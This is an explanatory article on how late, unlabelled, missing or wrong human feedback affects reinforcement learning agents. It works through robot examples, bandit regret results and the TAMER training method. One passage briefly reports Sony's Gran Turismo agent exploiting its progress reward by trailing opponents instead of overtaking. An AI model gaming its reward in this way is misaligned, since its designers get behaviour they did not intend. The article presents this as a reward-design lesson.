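# Delayed and Unreliable Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

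## How a reward reaches a learning agent, and what makes it late or unreliable

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called an agent improves by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the action, and it shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. In a board game, a few lines of code can compute the reward as soon as the game ends. In many other tasks, the reward depends on a person's judgement. That person may be on a different planet from the agent, may need half a second to press a key in a task that moves faster than that, or may have looked away at the moment that mattered. The judgement then arrives late, is attributed to the wrong action, is wrong, or never arrives.

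### The learning loop

A small wheeled robot has to cross a muddy yard to a charging post while an operator watches through a camera. Once a second, the robot's program reads its state, here its position in the yard, and picks an action: ahead, left or right. The operator, who may be one person or a team, sends back a reward that should reflect their judgement. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

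Researchers usually write this loop down as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) lists its five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so that older history adds nothing. The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counted for less:

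G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected value of G.

Two routes lead to the post, where the agent receives a reward of 10. The gravel path takes five steps and has no other rewards. The short cut takes three steps, and the operator gives −2 for the second, which crosses mud. With γ = 0.9, the gravel path returns 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, and the short cut returns 0.9 × (−2) + 0.9² × 10 = 6.3, so the best policy takes the gravel path. With γ = 0.5, the returns are about 0.6 and 1.5, so the best policy takes the short cut.

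On the gravel path, the agent receives the reward of 10 at the fifth step, but it earned that reward by turning onto the gravel at the start. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions a reward belongs to, and it is hard even when every reward arrives on time. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reports that an agent OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota learned about ten times more slowly from wins and losses alone than with a reward that also scored events during play.

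Mathewson argues that rewards come from people even when a program delivers them, because somebody wrote the program. Rewards that a person gives directly take a longer path, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The person watches the agent, an interface records a key press or a slider position, and software turns that record into something the agent can learn from. The person's knowledge, their tiredness and what the interface shows them all affect the result.

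### Late, unlabelled, missing or wrong

Suppose the operator's −2 for the mud reaches the robot three seconds after the wheels went in. If the message records which step the −2 is for, the reward is time-stamped and the delay does little harm, because the program can look up the step and make the correction it would have made earlier. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this case from sparse reward, where the designer chose to give a reward only at the end, as in a chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. According to Liotet, time-stamped delays usually slow learning without changing the agent's final performance.

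That slowness reduces the reward an agent collects if it is working while it learns. Regret measures this loss relative to the best choice available. Most of the theory concerns bandits, simplified problems in which the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and there is no state to track. In the results Liotet reviews, delay adds a term to the regret when rewards are random and multiplies the regret when an adversary sets them.

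A late judgement can also be stale because the agent has since changed the behaviour being judged. The −2 is still true of the old step, but it gives no information about the new route. The operator's standards may have changed too. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected but had not tested that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. If so, a +1 given last week reflects a lower standard than a +1 given today to an improved agent.

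Liotet calls a delay anonymous when the reward arrives without a label identifying the action that earned it. If a −2 for an earlier action arrives when the robot is back on gravel, a program that credits each reward to the latest action will wrongly lower its rating of gravel. One remedy from bandit research is to repeat the same option for a long stretch, so that any reward that arrives probably belongs to it. Another is to estimate the delay. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026), on the control of mobile phone networks, treats the delay as a random draw from an unknown distribution and trains a neural network to predict it.

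Coding agents face the same difficulty when the outcome of a repair arrives long after the agent looked up advice for it. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that links the outcome to the look-up with a confidence of 1.00 if the outcome includes the look-up's identifier. Otherwise, the system picks the best match among recent events in the same session and project and assigns a confidence of 0.75, or 0 if nothing fits. The 0.75 is a constant in the formula, so it doesn't measure how often these matches are correct.

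A reward is missing when no judgement ever arrives for a step. Recording it as zero can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In the yard example, suppose the operator watches the screen for only half of the muddy steps and the program fills the gaps with zeros. The mud's average reward rises from −2 to −1, so the short cut appears to return 0.9 × (−1) + 8.1 = 7.2, more than the gravel's 6.6. The robot then learns to drive through the mud, although the operator dislikes it as much as before. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) avoids this by giving the agent a non-numeric symbol for "unobservable". Knox and Stone's program skips its update when no key press comes, since the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped.

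Missing rewards differ from sparse rewards, where the agent receives the zeros and they are accurate. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also distinguishes missing rewards from hidden states, since a robot can know its exact position and still receive no reward for it.

Finally, a reward can arrive on time and labelled but still be wrong. For example, low sun makes wet mud look like gravel on the camera, and the operator sends 0. This is a corrupted reward, one that differs from what the operator would have given on seeing the true situation. Random slips in both directions largely average out over many crossings. Errors from the glare don't, because they shift the reward in the same direction every afternoon, so more data makes the agent's estimate more precise without correcting it. The definition also assumes that the operator has a settled judgement.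 Metz and colleagues caution that where the standard is subjective, as with aesthetic quality, a true reward function may not exist. Because people are sometimes "noisy, lazy, and/or inconsistent", in Mathewson's words, many systems smooth out their feedback by fitting a reward model, a learned function that predicts the operator's judgement.

Real operators combine these faults. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested their learning method with a simulated observer whose feedback had only two values, came late and at random, and did not last. One fault can also cause another. A correct −2 that has lost its label becomes a wrong reward for whichever action receives it, so it makes sense to check the time stamps before blaming the operator's judgement.

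### Late observations and late commands

The robot's camera picture or position reading can be late as well, so the program chooses a turn for a place the robot has already left. The command can also be late, so the wheels turn three steps after the program picks "left". Liotet treats these as two forms of one problem. When the lags are constant, they are equivalent and add up, so an observation two steps old and a command one step late amount to a delay of three steps.

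There is a standard repair. The agent takes the last state it observed and attaches every action it has chosen since, and for a delay of Δ steps *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) writes the combination as

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁).

This restores the Markov property, so ordinary learning methods work again, though they may need far more experience. A yard of 25 squares with three actions has 25 × 3³ = 675 combinations of square and action sequence at a delay of three steps, and about 1.5 million at a delay of ten.

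Late rewards and late observations differ most in their effect on an agent that has finished learning. Liotet proves that a longer observation or command delay lowers the best return any policy can reach, unless the world is fully predictable and the agent can calculate its present state from the old one. A late time-stamped reward does not lower the best possible return. Theorists who study late observations usually delay the reward too, because a prompt reward would give the agent early information about its state. For example, the agent could infer from a sudden −2 that the robot is in the mud before the picture arrives.

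### Counting the delay in steps

Three seconds matter little to an agent that decides once a minute. For one that decides a thousand times a second they are an age. The useful figure is the number of further decisions the agent makes before the judgement of one decision reaches it:

delay in steps = (round-trip signal time + judging time) / time between decisions

The signal time counts both ways, since the record of the action has to reach the operator and the judgement has to come back.

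Knox and Stone had people train an agent in Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain speed. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the program assumed that trainers take 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to respond. The time the signal takes to reach the agent is negligible, so the reward arrives between one and four steps late.

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, which NASA (2026) explains is too far to steer a rover by joystick. A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. If a rover made one decision a second and an operator judged each one instantly, the judgement would arrive about 1,500 decisions later, because the signal has to travel both ways. The distance varies, and at the 362 million kilometres given in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an account by the AI company Anthropic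 of drives in December 2025, the delay would be about 2,400 decisions.

A person who takes one second to respond is 10,000 decisions behind a trading program that decides every 100 microseconds. That program is fast, but the delay is still 1,000 decisions for one that decides every millisecond. *Analysis of Individual High-Frequency Traders' Buy–Sell Order Strategy* put the reactions of one group of twelve high-frequency traders in the range of milliseconds. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) describes markets in which people can no longer intervene in real time.

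| Case | Round-trip signal | Judging time | Between decisions | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with a trainer at the keyboard | about 0 | 0.2–0.6 s | 150 ms | 1 to 4 |
| Imagined rover at average Mars distance | 1,500 s | taken as 0 | 1 s | about 1,500 |
| Trading program with a person watching | about 0 | 1 s | 100 µs | 10,000 |

By this measure, feedback from a person at the next desk is more delayed for the trading program than feedback from Earth is for the rover. The figure is also the number of decisions the agent makes under the old policy before the first correction can reach it, and any of them may repeat the mistake.

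Designers can reduce the number of time steps by which feedback is delayed by having the agent make decisions less often. If a rover made one decision an hour, a quick operator's judgement would reach it before the next decision. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could easily judge single moves. But Knox and Stone warn that slower decisions can change the nature of a task. An agent flying a helicopter also cannot wait long between decisions.

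### Where the learner sits

The policy update does not have to run on the machine that acts. If it runs there, every reward has to cross the link before the agent can learn from it, so learning is subject to the whole delay. The agent also practises on the real equipment, and *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that exploratory actions there "do not come for free".

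If the learner runs at the operator's end, the robot sends back a log of states and actions, and the operator judges it there. The learner then trains on the completed record, so the rewards never cross the link. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a cycle of training a first policy on logs from the system's previous controller, running it, and training the next policy on the logs it produces. Distance lengthens each round, and the robot runs on its old policy until a new one arrives, but no reward is late for the learner because the record is complete before training starts. Liotet counts offline learners, which train on stored data, as unaffected by late rewards.

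Training in a simulator before launch can eliminate the delay, because the simulation can pause while the operator thinks. But the simulator may be inaccurate. If it models the mud as firm ground, an operator who gives prompt, honest rewards will still teach the robot to drive into it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that good simulators are rare for the systems that most need them, and that some systems are too complex to model properly.

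### Acts that no later reward can undo

A late reward can change only the decisions that come after it, and some actions leave no later decisions that matter. For example, the robot might drive into an open drain in the yard at step 40 and receive a correct, time-stamped reward of −100 at step 43. The learner then lowers its estimate of that action in that place, which will protect the next robot but won't get this one out of the drain. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in a similar way, although human drivers, not a learning agent, planned its routes. It drove into a sand trap in 2009, and after months of failed attempts to free it, NASA redesignated it a stationary science platform.

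Moving the learner to a system's logs does not solve this. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in such logs, so the learner has few examples of the drain. One option they describe is to state limits separately from the reward, as constraints on what the policy may do. A constraint can block the action before it happens, but only if somebody has foreseen the drain.

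### Adjusting the reward by hand

Designers who cannot shorten the delay often change the reward instead. In ad hoc reward engineering, they add or reweight reward terms by hand for one task until the agent behaves acceptably. This method has no general guarantee of producing the intended behaviour. Mathewson gives the example of Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. The agent earned reward for progress around the track, so it could collect plenty by following a fast opponent instead of risking an overtake. The designers therefore added a reward for passing.

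When judgements are late, the usual hand-designed addition is an interim reward, which the agent can compute immediately and use until the operator's judgement arrives, or instead of it. The yard robot could give itself −2 whenever its motors draw more current than usual, as they do in mud, but they also draw more current on a gravel ramp, so the robot would penalise itself there too.

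## Simulated robots whose rewards are held back on purpose

Human feedback usually has several faults at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from delay. In a simulator, researchers can compute a correct reward at every step and then withhold it for an exact number of steps. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues did this on four tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020). For comparison, they also delayed observations and commands in the same way.

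In the simplest task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a sliding cart, using five measurements and one control. In the other three, it had to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. The humanoid has 21 controls to set at every step. The researchers used two of the strongest learning programs of the time, D4PG and DMPO. Both train one neural network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows an action, and another, the policy, to choose actions with high estimated returns. The researchers trained each program five times on each task, for 30,000 episodes each time, and averaged the last 100 episodes to get its score. With no delay, D4PG scored 860 on the cart, 983 on the walker, 999 on the four-legged robot and 934 on the humanoid, out of a possible 1,000. DMPO did about as well except on the humanoid, where it scored 788.

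The researchers created the delay with a buffer between the simulator and the agent. At a delay of n steps, the agent received the reward from n steps earlier. They tried delays of up to 20 steps for observations and commands and up to 100 for rewards. Scores fell quickly when observations or commands were late. On three of the tasks, scores did not drop much until rewards were 100 steps late, but the humanoid's performance fell quickly as the reward delay grew.

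Small faults did far more harm when combined. In the mildest combined test, observations and commands were three steps late and rewards ten steps late, with some sensor noise and a few other disturbances. Each of these alone had left the agents close to their best scores, but together they cut D4PG's score from 860 to 482 on the cart and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid, where DMPO scored about 1. A designer who tests each fault separately could therefore badly overestimate how well a robot will perform when they occur together.

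### Why late rewards did less harm

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the agent can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, even over fairly long delays. The definition of the return shows how this is possible without any time stamps. Let rₜ be the reward earned at step t and Gₜ the return from step t onwards. If every reward arrives n steps late, the discounted sum that the learner receives from step t onwards is

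rₜ₋ₙ + γrₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γⁿGₜ.

The agent earned the first n rewards in this sum before step t, so its choice at step t cannot change them. The last term is the true return multiplied by a constant. The action with the highest true return therefore also gives the highest late sum.

The delay still makes learning harder. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so a delay of n steps shrinks the difference between a good and a bad action to γⁿ of its true size, which is 90% at 10 steps and 37% at 100. At 100 steps, the learner also has to detect that difference among 100 rewards that earlier actions earned. A short-sighted learner would do much worse, since with γ = 0.5 a delay of only 10 steps shrinks the difference to a thousandth. The argument also holds only if the delay is constant, because a varying delay would change the order of the rewards.

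Late observations, unlike late rewards, continue to harm the agent after training. If the pole has already tipped left when the agent receives an observation of it leaning right, the agent pushes the cart the wrong way. Neither D4PG nor DMPO had a record of its recent commands that it could use to work out the pole's current position.

Later work suggests that much of this loss was avoidable. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) points out that common simulated robot tasks contain no randomness in their physics, so an agent that keeps track of its commands could in principle do as well as if there were no delay. Randomness can make the loss unavoidable. Suppose an agent earns 1 for naming the face of a coin that is flipped again at every step. If it sees the coin at once, it earns 1 every time, but if it sees only the previous flip, it has to guess and earns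 0.5 on average. In the paper's tests with simulated robots, performance without noise dropped when a delay was introduced but fell little further as the delay grew. With random noise added to the commands, performance kept falling as the delay grew.

### Adding recent actions to the state

The standard repair, attaching the latest actions to the last observed state, becomes expensive as the delay grows. With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of d steps, the number of combinations is

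|S| × |A|ᵈ,

because each extra step of delay splits every existing combination into |A| new ones.

For example, if a robot can move left or right in a corridor of five squares, a delay of three steps gives 5 × 2³ = 40 combinations of last observed square and later moves. A delay of 20 steps gives more than five million, although the robot is still in one of five squares. Combinations can't be counted this way for robots with continuous controls, but the input to the policy still grows. At a delay of 20 steps, the humanoid's policy would receive 420 numbers describing past commands in addition to the 67 that describe its body.

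When the delay varies, the agent has to store enough past actions to cover the longest possible delay. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, measured such variation in the WiFi link between a computer and a flying robot. They recommend also adding the current delay to the state, so that the policy can account for the observation's age. In their tests, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning program, did little better than chance when it used only the late observations. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* describes a simpler method, which converts a random delay with a known maximum into a constant one so that methods designed for constant delays apply.

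### Merging combinations that lead to the same place

Many of the 40 combinations in the corridor are redundant. A robot last seen in square 2 that has since moved right, right and left is now in square 3. So is a robot last seen in square 4 that has since moved left, left and right. The best next move is the same in both cases, so the learner can treat them as one state. Merging all such combinations leaves at most five states, however long the delay.

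*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* turns this idea into a general method. A homomorphism is a mapping that merges states without changing the rewards or the odds of what comes next. The method merges two combinations if they imply the same probabilities for the robot's present state. The paper proves that when the world has no randomness, at most |S| merged states remain and the best policy for them is also the best for the original delayed problem. The experience needed then grows no faster than it would without a delay.

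In a random world, two combinations rarely imply exactly the same probabilities. The method can still merge combinations whose probabilities are close. The paper gives a limit on the return lost by merging, which depends on how much the rewards and next-state probabilities differ within each merged group.

Finding these groups is impractical for robots with continuous movements, so the version the researchers tested, D²HPG, uses a shortcut that is exact only when there is no randomness. Once the late observations arrive, the program matches each state with the action taken there and trains an ordinary policy and critic on this undelayed record. It then trains a second policy to choose the actions that the first would. This second policy controls the robot, using only the old state and the recent actions.

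The researchers trained each method for a million steps on six simulated robots, with five runs per task. The table gives average returns over all of training, so both slow learning and a poor final policy lower a score. BPQL is an earlier method that also adds actions to the state but learns their value more efficiently.

| Task | No delay | 20 steps, delay ignored | 20 steps, SAC with actions added | 20 steps, BPQL | 20 steps, D²HPG |
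|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,279 | −84 | 697 | 2,070 | 2,694 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,608 | −262 | 111 | 2,861 | 4,089 |
| Hopper | 2,435 | 28 | 299 | 1,527 | 1,819 |
| Walker2d | 3,305 | 55 | 347 | 847 | 1,152 |
| Humanoid | 3,228 | 363 | 341 | 1,198 | 1,830 |
| Inverted pendulum | 964 | 24 | 341 | 568 | 637 |

Simply adding the actions worked well on some tasks at short delays. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored 2,231 at a delay of 5 steps, close to the score with no delay, but only 299 at 20 steps. D²HPG scored highest on all six tasks at 20 steps, though it recovered less than half of the undelayed return on HalfCheetah. At 5 and 10 steps, a method that imitates an undelayed policy beat D²HPG on Ant and Walker2d.

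D²HPG was no more robust to noise than BPQL. When the researchers disturbed the commands with noise equal to 10% of the largest possible command, at a delay of 10 steps, D²HPG kept 65% of its noise-free score on HalfCheetah and BPQL kept 75%. BPQL was also more robust on two of the other four tasks. D²HPG also assumes a constant delay. Rewards arrive together with the observations, so these scores don't isolate the effect of late rewards.

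### The cost of delay in bandit problems

In a walking task, it is hard to separate the effect of delay from the difficulty of walking. Bandit problems remove that difficulty because no choice affects what is available later. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much delay adds to regret when every reward carries a time stamp.

They first assume that each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the delays do not depend on the rewards. Their method puts each reward that arrives into a queue for the option that earned it. An ordinary bandit program, designed for prompt rewards, then runs on the queues. Whenever it picks an option, it receives the next reward in that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps playing that option until one of its rewards arrives. This works because a reward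 from 500 choices ago is as informative about the option as one from a moment ago.

The expected regret is then at most the regret without delay plus one term for each option. Each term is the product of the option's gap, which is how much worse it is on average than the best option, and the largest number of its rewards that the agent is expected to be waiting for at any one time.

Suppose two options have average rewards that differ by 0.2, and each reward arrives 500 choices late. If the agent picks at random while it waits for the first reward, it takes the worse option about 250 times and loses about 250 × 0.2 = 50 in reward. If it stuck to one option, it would lose either nothing or 100. The loss from waiting is the same whether the agent goes on to make 5,000 choices or five million, so the loss per choice becomes negligible over a long run.

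Delays can also vary. If they are drawn independently with an average of 500, a few may be extremely long, but the paper's formula puts the expected peak number of outstanding rewards at no more than about 695 over a million choices. The average delay therefore matters much more than the occasional very late reward.

The result changes if an adversary sets the pay-offs, which means that they may follow any sequence, including one designed to defeat the learner. The regret is then relative to the best single option in hindsight, and the delays must not depend on the agent's choices. An old reward may now say little about an option's current pay-off, so the queues no longer work. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of a bandit program in turn. With a constant delay of d, they need d + 1 copies, and each one receives its reward before its next turn. No copy experiences any delay,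 but each learns from only a small share of the choices. If the regret of one program over T choices is at most c√T, where c is a constant, the total for all the copies is at most

(d + 1) × c√(T / (d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × c√T.

A delay of 500 multiplies this limit on regret by about 22 compared with prompt rewards, but in 2013 the researchers had not proved that a better method was impossible for bandits.

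According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best achievable regret against an adversary is on the order of √(TK) + √D, where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. Delay adds a term here too, but this one keeps growing. At a constant delay of 500, D is 500T, so the extra regret is roughly 22√T, ignoring constant factors. The improvement over the 2013 method is largest when there are many options. With 100 options, the 2013 method gives a limit of about 224√T, while the best possible is about 32√T.

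### What a time stamp is worth

All of these results assume that the agent knows which choice earned each reward. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, where the agent receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive at each step. An advertiser has this problem when sales come in some time after people have seen several different adverts. If the delay comes from a person's reaction time, a program can spread each reward over the steps it probably refers to, but a sum of rewards from many unknown steps gives it much less information about which choices earned them.

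Their solution is to play each option for a long stretch. Some rewards from the previous option arrive at the start of the stretch, and some of the current option's rewards arrive after it ends. If each reward is between 0 and 1, this shifts the expected total for the stretch by no more than the average delay in steps. With an average delay of 50 steps, the average reward measured over 100 steps could be wrong by as much as 0.5, which makes it useless. Over 5,000 steps, the error is at most 0.01.

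The agent plays every remaining option in this way, drops any whose average is clearly below the best, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. One variant adds a "bridge" between rounds. During the bridge, the agent plays a surviving option and discards the feedback, so that leftover feedback from one round doesn't distort the next.

In theory, if an agent without time stamps knows the average delay and a reasonable upper limit on it, its regret grows at essentially the same rate as with time stamps, and the extra regret from delay is still proportional to the average delay. However, time-stamped methods need no advance information about the delay and can switch options at any time.

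The difference was larger in the experiments. Pike-Burke and colleagues used two options with average pay-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 and ran each method for 250,000 choices, 200 times. Their methods had higher regret than the queue method, which had the time stamps, and the ratio between them settled at a constant. In one test the delays averaged 50 steps but varied widely, and a version that allowed for this variation had only just discarded the worse option when the run ended. Recording which action each reward belongs to usually takes far less effort than making that many choices. A walking robot also can't repeat one movement thousands of times, as the methods' long stretches would require, although it could keep a whole policy fixed while the rewards come in.

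### Rewards for a policy the agent no longer follows

A time stamp shows which action a reward belongs to, but the agent's policy may have changed since that action. Learning from old experience is normal in this field. D4PG stored up to two million past steps and DMPO one million, so much of their training data came from earlier policies. Old data does little harm when the critic learns from one step at a time, because an action in a given state has the same result whichever policy chose it, but it matters when a reward reflects a series of choices, such as an operator's single score for an entire crossing of the yard.

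Importance weighting corrects for the change. The learner multiplies each old reward by

w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy.

Suppose the yard robot used to turn left at a fork half the time and now does so 80% of the time. The operator gives +1 for left and −2 for right. The old rewards average −0.5, which is a poor measure of how the robot behaves now. Left turns get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and right turns get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4, which equals the new policy's average reward.

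If one score covers several decisions, the learner has to multiply their weights together, and the product soon varies widely. With 20 such decisions in a row, it ranges from almost zero to about 12,000, so a handful of old runs determine the estimate. A common rule of thumb for how many fresh runs the old ones are worth is to divide the number of old runs by the average squared weight. By that rule, 1,000 old runs are worth about 735 fresh ones for a single decision, 46 for ten and two for 20.

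The size of the policy change matters as much as the number of decisions. If the robot had only gone from turning left 50% of the time to 55%, the 1,000 old runs would still be worth about 820 at 20 forks, but only seven at 500. An operator who scores long runs late can keep the feedback useful by letting the policy change only slightly before the scores arrive. Designers can also cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the original error. Weighting can't help with actions the old policy never took, because there are no rewards to reweight, and it doesn't correct for changes in the operator's standards.

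Ramstedt and colleagues used the delay itself to avoid weights in one situation. If observations arrive two steps late and commands take effect three steps late, an action chosen now can't affect anything the agent receives for the next five steps. The program can therefore take a stored run of up to five steps and replace its actions with ones the current policy would choose. The run's observations and rewards remain valid because none of the replaced actions had yet influenced them. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting program learned considerably better than SAC, even though both had the recent actions in their state. The replacement is valid only for runs no longer than the delay, so it would not make an old score for a long crossing of the yard usable.

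## People training agents in real time: slow key presses and late takeovers

When a person watches an agent and reacts to what it does, the delay varies from one reaction to the next and nobody knows its exact length, unlike in the simulator experiments, where researchers set the delay themselves. The delay rarely exceeds a few seconds, but a fast agent makes many decisions in that time and has to work out which of them the person was judging. The person's attention and standards also change during a session.

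### Spreading a key press over recent steps

Knox and Stone called their 2009 method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for praise and another for punishment. The agent uses these signals to learn a model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. It takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

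Unlike most reinforcement learning agents, a TAMER agent does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before judging it. In Mountain Car, for example, a trainer may praise the car for rolling backwards, away from the goal, because it needs the run-up. The agent only has to work out which of the last few steps the trainer was judging.

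To do this, Knox and Stone assume a probability density f(x) for the trainer's reaction time. If a step began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it, its share of the credit is

c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx,

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. The shares add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, because studies of response times suggest that people cannot react faster than that.

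For Mountain Car, with its 150-millisecond steps, Knox and Stone used a uniform density over the assumed range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A step's share is therefore the part of it that falls within that range, divided by 0.4 seconds. If the key press comes at the end of a step, the shares are:

| Step | Time before the key press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
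| One earlier | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program blends the descriptions of these steps in proportion to their shares. It compares the model's prediction for the blend with the trainer's signal, then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Suppose a simplified model stores one rating for pushing left and one for pushing right, both starting at 0. The car pushes left twice and then right twice, and the trainer sends +1. The blend is 75% left and 25% right, so with a learning rate of 0.2, the rating for left rises by 0.15 and the rating for right by 0.05. A program that credited only the latest step would have raised the rating for right by 0.2 and not changed the rating for left.

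The rule assumes that each key press refers to a single step. Knox and Stone accept that this is sometimes wrong, but they expect little harm because the rule spreads the credit over several steps. A wrong density could do more damage. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) reports a lag of about 660 milliseconds between a robot's movement and the person's response. A Mountain Car trainer with that lag would be judging a step that ended 0.60 seconds before the key press, and the rule would give that step no credit.

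### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games. Tetris was slow enough that the agent did not need the credit rule. Nine people trained Tetris agents. Each person did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone counted the third. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Sarsa(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning program, cleared about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

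TAMER's advantage was that it learned quickly. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. An earlier genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

Knox and Stone tested the credit rule on Mountain Car by having 19 people each train three agents for 20 attempts at the hill, with the first agent as practice. They compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents reached the top faster than the first version throughout, and faster than the second for the first five attempts, after which the second did about as well. Over all 20 attempts, the TAMER agents took less total time than either version.

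The result depended heavily on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, so programming knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The study had no Mountain Car agent without the credit rule, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from handling the delay.

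TAMER needs a trainer who can judge behaviour soon after it happens. Knox and Stone say the method might need changes when the trainer cannot always see the behaviour or when the behaviour's results appear late. In both cases, the trainer lacks the information to judge promptly, and a better estimate of reaction time would not provide it.

### Learning from screen images

Knox and Stone used a simple linear model and features chosen by a programmer. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network. Its input was the two latest screen images from the Atari game Bowling, which together contain 51,200 pixel values. Before the human training began, the researchers trained part of the network to compress these images into 100 numbers, so the network had far less to learn from the trainer's signals.

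People gave a signal only about once every 25 steps. To learn more from each signal, the program stored them all and reused them to update the model every 10 steps. Warnell and colleagues also widened the reaction-time window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The game ran at about 20 steps a second, so each key press applied equally to about 76 steps. A wide window is less likely to miss the step the trainer meant, but it applies the same judgement to dozens of others.

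Nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER failed to learn a useful policy from the same images in the same time. Two leading reinforcement learning programs that learned from the game score also failed, and earlier research had found that such programs did poorly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

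### Judging the agent against its own past behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer's signal depends only on the state and the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. People on Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, trained the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (high praise).

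The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some dogs behaved badly by walking straight through the green squares, some took a safe but slow route, and others took the best route. In the final round, every dog took the safe, slow route. Every trainer therefore saw the same first step in that round, but the average feedback for it was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had taken the slow route and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

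MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people judge an action relative to the agent's current policy. They model this with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the slow route 6 and the best route 8. The slow route has an advantage of 4 and earns praise when the dog usually takes the bad route, but it has an advantage of −2 and earns punishment when the dog usually takes the best route.

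The advantage function does not fit the dog experiment perfectly. Repeating the slow route has an advantage of 0, but trainers punished the dog for it. They may have expected the dog to improve from one round to the next.

Relative judgement also explains why trainers praise a good action less once the agent takes it reliably. This is a problem for TAMER because weaker praise lowers the signal it predicts. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for standing still near a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stood still. After the trainer rewarded this once, the robot started to drive forward, because the small reward had lowered its prediction for standing still below its prediction for driving.

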